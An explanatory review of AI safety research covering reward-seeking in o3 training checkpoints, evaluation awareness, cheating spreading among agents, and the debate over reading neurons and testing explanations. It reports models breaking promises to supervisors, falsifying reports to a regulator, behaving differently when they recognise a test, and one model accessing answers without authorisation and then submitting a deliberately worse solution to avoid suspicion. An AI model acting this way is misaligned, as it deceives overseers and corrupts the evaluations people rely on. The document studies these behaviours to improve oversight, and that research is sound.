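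A model could have alternative goals besides a good grade. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, describes reward-seeking in *Fitness-Seekers* as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally. A model might, for example, seek approval only so that nobody changes its parameters. Redwood considers it far from certain that such motives will arise.

A system's training history may give clues about which goal it has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents pursued in the new environments. If this pattern also holds for large language models, testers could use it to decide which alternative goals to test for first.

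### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but does the work properly because it infers that a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward.

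To measure reward-seeking, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI had to make the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's. They could have described the conflict in a prompt, but a capable model may treat such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model had learned, in three steps:

1. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
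2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and users liked, never how an AI system behaved.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The measure is

gap = (rate of style *f* when the grader prefers *f* and users prefer the opposite) − (rate of style *f* when these preferences are reversed)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The test needs the grader and users to have opposite preferences, because in early trials that gave only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style and reasoned that the leadership must favour it too.

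The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that training had worked least well. The method was also tested on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. As one would expect, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was larger, at 86 points compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

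They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, because that should have widened all the gaps.

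In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
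| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who saw only the late version that broke 9% of its promises might call it fairly honest. The other copy broke nearly all of its promises, and it differed only in what it had learned from the documents about the grader and the leadership. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the model was tempted to falsify reports to a regulator.

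These results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked. Olmo may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced it enough to tell. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but gives little indication of how often it does.

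### Would more varied training help?

The usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal is to vary the training, but this may make reward-seeking more likely. An agent that learned to run right because the coin was always there will stop doing so once it has trained with coins in many places. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

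Training on more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose a developer runs a million training episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100,000 episodes of reinforcement if there are ten kinds, but only 100 if there are 10,000. The strategy "work out what the grader will reward" can earn reward in all million episodes either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

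But "work out what the user wants" is just as general a strategy as reward-seeking, so variety in training doesn't favor either one by itself. Training favors reward-seeking in episodes where the grader rewards something the user would not want, such as code that passes the tests by cheating. Developers can fix the grader. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects.

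### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Researchers can measure this awareness by asking the model whether a given conversation comes from a test or from real use, and checking how often it is right. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. With white-box access, they can look for signs of awareness in the model's activations.

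Developers report some of these measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise several from 2026, mostly about models' awareness of graders. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been affecting what the model did.

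OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that it knew it was being evaluated. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the newer model is as aligned as the older one if it recognises more of the tests.

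How much weaker depends on how often the model recognises a test and what it does then. If *a* is the share of test cases it recognises,

measured failure rate = *a* × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *a*) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises a test, so the failure rate in real use would be the measured rate divided by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of test cases it recognises. For a measured rate of 1%, that gives 1.05% if the model recognises 5% of the cases, and 10% if it recognises 90%. This correction assumes that the recognised cases are otherwise typical, which is probably wrong because a scenario that offers a model the chance to do something terrible often looks staged. The model could therefore recognise only 5% of the cases overall but nearly all of the few that matter most.

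Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In one o3 transcript from the promise experiment, the model considered whether the scenario was testing its honesty, decided that the grader would only run the code, and broke its promise. Awareness can also distort tests of ability. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A safety case that relies on a model being unable to do something harmful therefore needs evidence that the model was trying when it was tested.

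Testers can address a model's awareness of being tested by making tests more like real use or by studying records of real use. They can also suppress signs of this awareness inside the model and see whether it behaves worse. None of these methods gives an exact amount by which to discount an ordinary test score. Good results therefore support a safety case best when testers also measured awareness on the same cases and found little of it, or found that suppressing it made no difference to the model's behavior.

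### Groups of agents

Developers usually test models one at a time, but companies increasingly run many agents together. Reward-seeking agents may be bad at conspiring. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that they generally have no common goal, since each seeks only the reward for its own current actions. But bad behaviour could still spread if agents copied one another.

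Agents might almost never cheat alone but have a 40% chance of starting to cheat when they see another agent do it. If each cheat is visible to three agents that haven't cheated yet, it leads to 1.2 more cheats on average, and those lead to others. If it is visible to only two, the average is 0.8 and the spread tends to die out. The same model could therefore behave well in one arrangement and badly in another, and testing a single agent would give the same reassuring result for both.

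The o3 experiments can't show whether real agents behave like this. Schoen, one of the researchers on that study, says its models were almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, but newer ones presumably are. If a hospital uses one agent to rate patients, another to assign beds and a third to check the other two, its safety case needs tests of all three working together, including tests in which one has already started to cheat.

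## How much of a large network can researchers now read?

Researchers can now describe what most individual neurons do in some large language models, and they have traced some narrow behaviours from input to output. They still can't explain most of what such a model does, or show that they haven't missed anything in it. In late 2026 they began to argue publicly about how much the recent progress on neurons changes these limits.

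### What there is to read

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers reads the list and adds to it:

list after a layer = list before it + output of attention + output of the neurons

Attention works across tokens, while the 14,336 neurons in each layer work on one token at a time. Each neuron has its own output vector, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If the vector pushes the output towards the token "fever", an activation of 2 pushes twice as hard as an activation of 1.

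### Probes and lenses

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To find out whether a triage model represents chest pain, researchers could collect 1,000 patients' messages, label each one by whether the patient has chest pain, and record the residual stream at one layer. They would then fit a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability of chest pain = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

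The *h*'s are the recorded numbers, and the *w*'s and *b* are the probe's parameters. A score of 2 means a probability of 88%. If the probe does well on new messages, the information is present at that layer. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but researchers must know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. The model may also carry the information without using it for the rating.

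The logit lens needs no labels. Researchers take the residual stream at a middle layer and skip straight to the model's final step, which produces the token probabilities. This shows which tokens the model would favour at that point. It might show, for example, the layer at which "4" becomes more probable than "2" in a patient's rating. In early layers the result is often nonsense, because the later layers would have changed the residual stream a great deal.

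Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes the later layers into account. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement behind it. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the numbers at the final layer move, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The averages form a matrix *J*, and the lens scores each token by

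score of token *t* = *u*ₜ · (*J* *h*)

where *h* is the residual stream at that layer and *u*ₜ is the list of numbers the model uses to score token *t* in its final step. Without *J*, this would be the logit lens.

The patterns that the Jacobian lens picks out make up what its inventors call the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding reasoning abilities. Fluent speech, grammar and simple factual recall mostly happen elsewhere. Even a perfect reading of the J-space would therefore reveal a lot about the model's deliberate reasoning but miss most of its other processing.

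### Why the field moved away from neurons

Long before these lenses existed, researchers tried to read networks one neuron at a time. Some neurons in image networks had obvious functions, such as detecting curves. Others were polysemantic, which means they responded to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

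The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simplified version in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this example stores no extra concepts, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. The drawback is that concepts can interfere with each other. If a text mentions a cat and bread, all three neurons fire whether or not it also mentions a chair. The scheme works only if few concepts are active at once.

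Real networks can represent a concept with any mixture of activations, so researchers think of a concept as a direction in the space of all possible activations. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles and interfere only slightly.

If networks store concepts this way, studying one neuron at a time is a poor way to understand those concepts, because neuron 1 takes part in both "cat" and "chair". But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose one concept raises the activations of two neurons, and another raises the activation of the first but lowers that of the second. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

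Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons why researchers gave up on neurons. A model's representation of a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are mixed together in the activations, researchers can try to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It first turns the activations *x* into feature strengths *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

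*f* = max(0, *W*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *D* *f* + *c*

The matrices *W* and *D* and the lists *b* and *c* are the autoencoder's own parameters. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = |*x* − rebuilt *x*|² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. Suppose λ is 0.1. Two features with strengths 3 and 2 that leave a squared error of 1 have a loss of 1.5. Twenty features whose strengths add up to 12 might cut the error to 0.5, but their loss would be 1.7, so training, which minimises the loss, leads to the description with two features. A person or another language model names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

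In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), sparse autoencoders applied to the network's early layers revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed when examining single neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median autoencoder feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0.

The features were less useful in practice. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors of harmful intent in users' requests did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data when built from sparse autoencoder features than an ordinary probe did, and the team shifted its main effort to other work. In *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, a member of the team calls sparse autoencoders one of several useful tools, good for suggesting hypotheses when researchers are confused. Simple baselines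 also beat sparse autoencoders on AxBench, a test of detecting and steering concepts, according to *Methodological disaster zone*.

The autoencoder only approximates the model, and nobody can interpret the part it fails to reconstruct. A larger dictionary may also split one concept into several narrower ones, so the list of features depends partly on the researchers' choices. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even for a network with random parameters.

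### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. An attribution graph tries to show this for a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic build one in three steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the neurons will add to the residual stream, in the same layer and later ones, from what goes into them.
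2. They run the prompt through a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the neurons. They add a correction for whatever the features get wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then just its activation multiplied by a weight.
3. They discard the weak links, group similar features, and check the result by changing features in the original model.

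In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step, although the word never appeared in its output.

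Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who published these graphs in 2025, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a hospital that understood why its triage model gave one patient a "4" would need another graph for the next patient.

### Putting activations into words

Two newer methods describe activations in sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model that developers train to answer questions about activations. They insert an activation into the prompt in place of a word and ask, for example, what language the original text was in. Training requires questions whose answers researchers already know.

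In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers. When the researchers asked one why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. The researchers think their simple training method made both problems worse.

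Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need known answers. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover *h*. The researchers train both to reduce

loss = average of |*h* − reconstruction of *h*|²

They report the result as a share of the variation in the activations:

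share explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of |*h* − mean *h*|²)

If the reconstructor ignored the text and always guessed the mean, the share of the variation it recovered would be 0. The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they did not recover 20% to 40% of the variation from the text.

This formula doesn't reward text for being true or readable. In some early trials, the texts became garbled while the reconstructions improved, because the two copies had in effect developed a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on ordinary summaries and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far.

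The verbaliser's texts have already helped researchers find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model had written any Russian, which led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The method also picked up signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned the suspicion in writing. The researchers use these rates only for comparisons, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

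The verbaliser's texts often get details wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the verbaliser's text to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the couplet with a different word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house".

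### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Nick Cammarata works at the company Goodfire and had helped to make the original case for superposition. The essay spread widely, and the dispute that followed involved three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The parts of a network have roles that people can describe.
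- Those roles combine into explanations of what the network does.
- The explanations are complete enough to rule something out, such as a triage model ever giving a patient a lower priority because of their surname.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, and evidence for the first is only a start on the other two.

### Most neurons have a describable role

Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and standards, so the figures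 don't show how much networks have changed. Cammarata attributes the higher figure to both better tools and more modern models.

The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Judges might count this as one job or several, depending on how strict they are. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

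Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1 and found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). When he retrained the network with more modern connections between its layers, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had the most confusing ones. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car. This is his best evidence against superposition, but it comes from an image network.

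Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a language model more systematically. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the average loss was 2, it rose by 0.058, and the probability of the right next token fell by about 6% on average.

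They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text, and few random passages would activate a neuron that responds to Colorado. A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as the Colorado neuron, which occasionally responds to tornadoes.

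Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, answered much of the case against neurons as units of analysis by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the author of a Gospel. It adds the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, so it is not the case of polysemanticity that its inputs alone would suggest. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

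Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it gains if people believe networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a reason to want others to replicate the results. Shone and Dunlap's results provide some replication, using a different method and model.

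The evidence for the first claim is therefore good, at least for strong activations on ordinary text. The exact percentage is still uncertain, and another team studying neuron use plans its own test of the 90% figure.

### Roles explain some behaviours

The second claim has good support for narrow tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, then kept a small circuit of neurons working normally while they fixed all the others at their average values:

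faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) ÷ (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If the whole model scores "are" 4 points above the wrong verb, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points above, and the model with every neuron fixed scores the two verbs equally, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also fixed the circuit and left everything else working. If the circuit is good, the model should then score the right verb barely higher than the wrong one.

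About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Neurons had looked worse in earlier studies because those studies examined the combined output of each layer's neurons, which mixes the individual activations together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used neurons instead of transcoder features to trace how the model gets from a city to its state to the state's capital.

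But choosing a verb is a very small part of what a language model does. A separate study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for ordinary text. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment, and counted the neurons that had to stay on for each token. In the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a larger number of neurons but a smaller share of their total.

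| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At one description a second, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token. AI agents can read much faster, but they would still have to condense the descriptions into something a nurse or an auditor could use.

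The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, which left out an expert that is always switched on. Once inneratom-ai counted that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% at the same loss.

Even a complete set of neuron descriptions would leave the connections between neurons unexplained. The 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B communicate through a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so they have to share it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and the connections could still be hard to read because of superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner,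 Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two unrelated parts of a network can have a strong connection simply because their signals overlap in the residual stream. A researcher who traced that connection might infer a function that doesn't exist.

This is close to the sceptics' main complaint. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. "Hunch" seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published measurements, but the objection that describing neurons doesn't by itself explain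 behaviour still holds. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Nobody can yet rule much out

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood by anyone, and that he thinks the Goodfire essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still be unable to explain more than a tiny part of the computation they carry out together. That computation depends on how neurons interact, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons.

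Even a small unexplained remainder could matter a great deal to the hospital. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so 3.3 million poles. If researchers don't understand 2–4% of these poles, that is between 65,000 and 130,000 of them. A dependence on surnames could involve a few of those, or a combination of neurons that each have an ordinary description.

Average loss is also a poor test for rare faults. If removing the weak activations changed one token in a million from a correct "2" to a wrong "4", and the loss on that token rose by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. Goodfire's experiment allowed a rise thousands of times larger, so the weak activations it removed could include some that determine a few patients' ratings.

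The choice of texts matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how accurate the neuron descriptions remain on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description based on ordinary web pages may be accurate for those pages but wrong for input an attacker chooses.

Incomplete tools can still find problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If researchers found that a neuron for surnames changed a patient's rating, the hospital would have good reason to stop using the model. If they found no such neuron, the model might still use surnames in another way.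 To rule that out, they would have to bound the effect of everything they hadn't explained. Gross and colleagues did this with compact proofs for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, but nobody has done it for a large language model.

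## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

A partial explanation of a network helps the hospital only if it is true, and a false one can be just as convincing. Researchers have therefore developed tests that don't depend on whether an explanation sounds right, and several popular explanation methods have failed these tests.

### Convincing or correct?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately describe the process that produced the output. Suppose the triage model gives a man with chest pain a four and adds, "The pain began after a heavy meal, which suggests indigestion." A nurse might well accept this explanation, but it is unfaithful if the model gave him a four because of his spelling mistakes. "He got a four because he misspelled three words"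 would then be the faithful explanation, and the hospital would badly need to know it, even though it sounds absurd.

Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it, because that requires knowing how the model reached its output, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

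Models designed to be interpretable, such as networks with a layer of named concepts, need the same tests as any other model. Some researchers treated attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

### Ways to test an explanation

The most direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. If the heavy meal explains the man's rating, deleting it from his message should make a four less likely. For explanations that consist of highlighted words, researchers use two measures:

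comprehensiveness = *p*(whole message) − *p*(message without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(whole message) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to its original rating. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near zero. If *p* is 0.8 for the whole message, 0.3 without the highlighted words and 0.7 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1, which supports the explanation.

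Deleting words can mislead testers, because the gaps alone may make a message strange enough to change the rating. Redundancy causes a worse problem. If a patient has chest pain and very low blood oxygen, and either would be enough for a level one, deleting either one alone leaves the rating unchanged, so testers might conclude that neither mattered. Parts of a network can also be redundant, and when researchers switch one off, another sometimes compensates.

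An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do with new inputs. If the model gave a rating of four because of the meal, it should give a more urgent rating to a man with the same pain who hadn't eaten. An explanation that doesn't improve such predictions may fit one case, but it doesn't help the hospital predict how the model will rate the next patient.

Researchers can also run the explanation method on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. If the resulting explanation looks just as good, the explanation of the trained network may not depend on anything the network learned.

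Explanations simplify, so none is likely to pass every test on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input. Potts describes a more pessimistic view, that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex for anyone to use. He grants that this may be true of current methods but is optimistic about finding better ones. A graded measure would at least show how much faithfulness a short explanation loses.

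### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change as the parameters are replaced. Maps based on the plain gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each pixel) did change, but maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed.

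In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of each picture that looked relevant. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird" because that is where people would look.

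With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the bird remained visible in the maps after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched those in the original map, and anyone judging by eye would have missed the mismatch.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains one object, nearly any map will highlight it, whether the network is trained or random. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The original failures are still a good reason to distrust the method on ordinary pictures, but they don't show that it is insensitive to the network in every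 task.

Newer methods have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scanner measures so many places that some will appear to respond by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated measurements and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass.

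To repeat the salmon experiment on a language model, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random parameters and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this to some extent. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove weak correlations like these, but not effects that are well above chance in a trained network and just as large in a random one. A probe can produce such effects because even a random network turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different numbers.

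They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a comparison against explicit alternatives. Suppose a probe for chest pain is 90% accurate on the trained triage model, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers then fit the same kind of probe to *B* random versions of the network and count the number, *k*, that do at least as well:

*p*-value = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

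If none of 20 random versions reaches 90%, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. But if the random versions average 75%, training accounts for only 15 of the 40 points above guessing. Researchers can also randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained network, each of which tests a different alternative explanation. Several of these controls need very little computation, even for large models.

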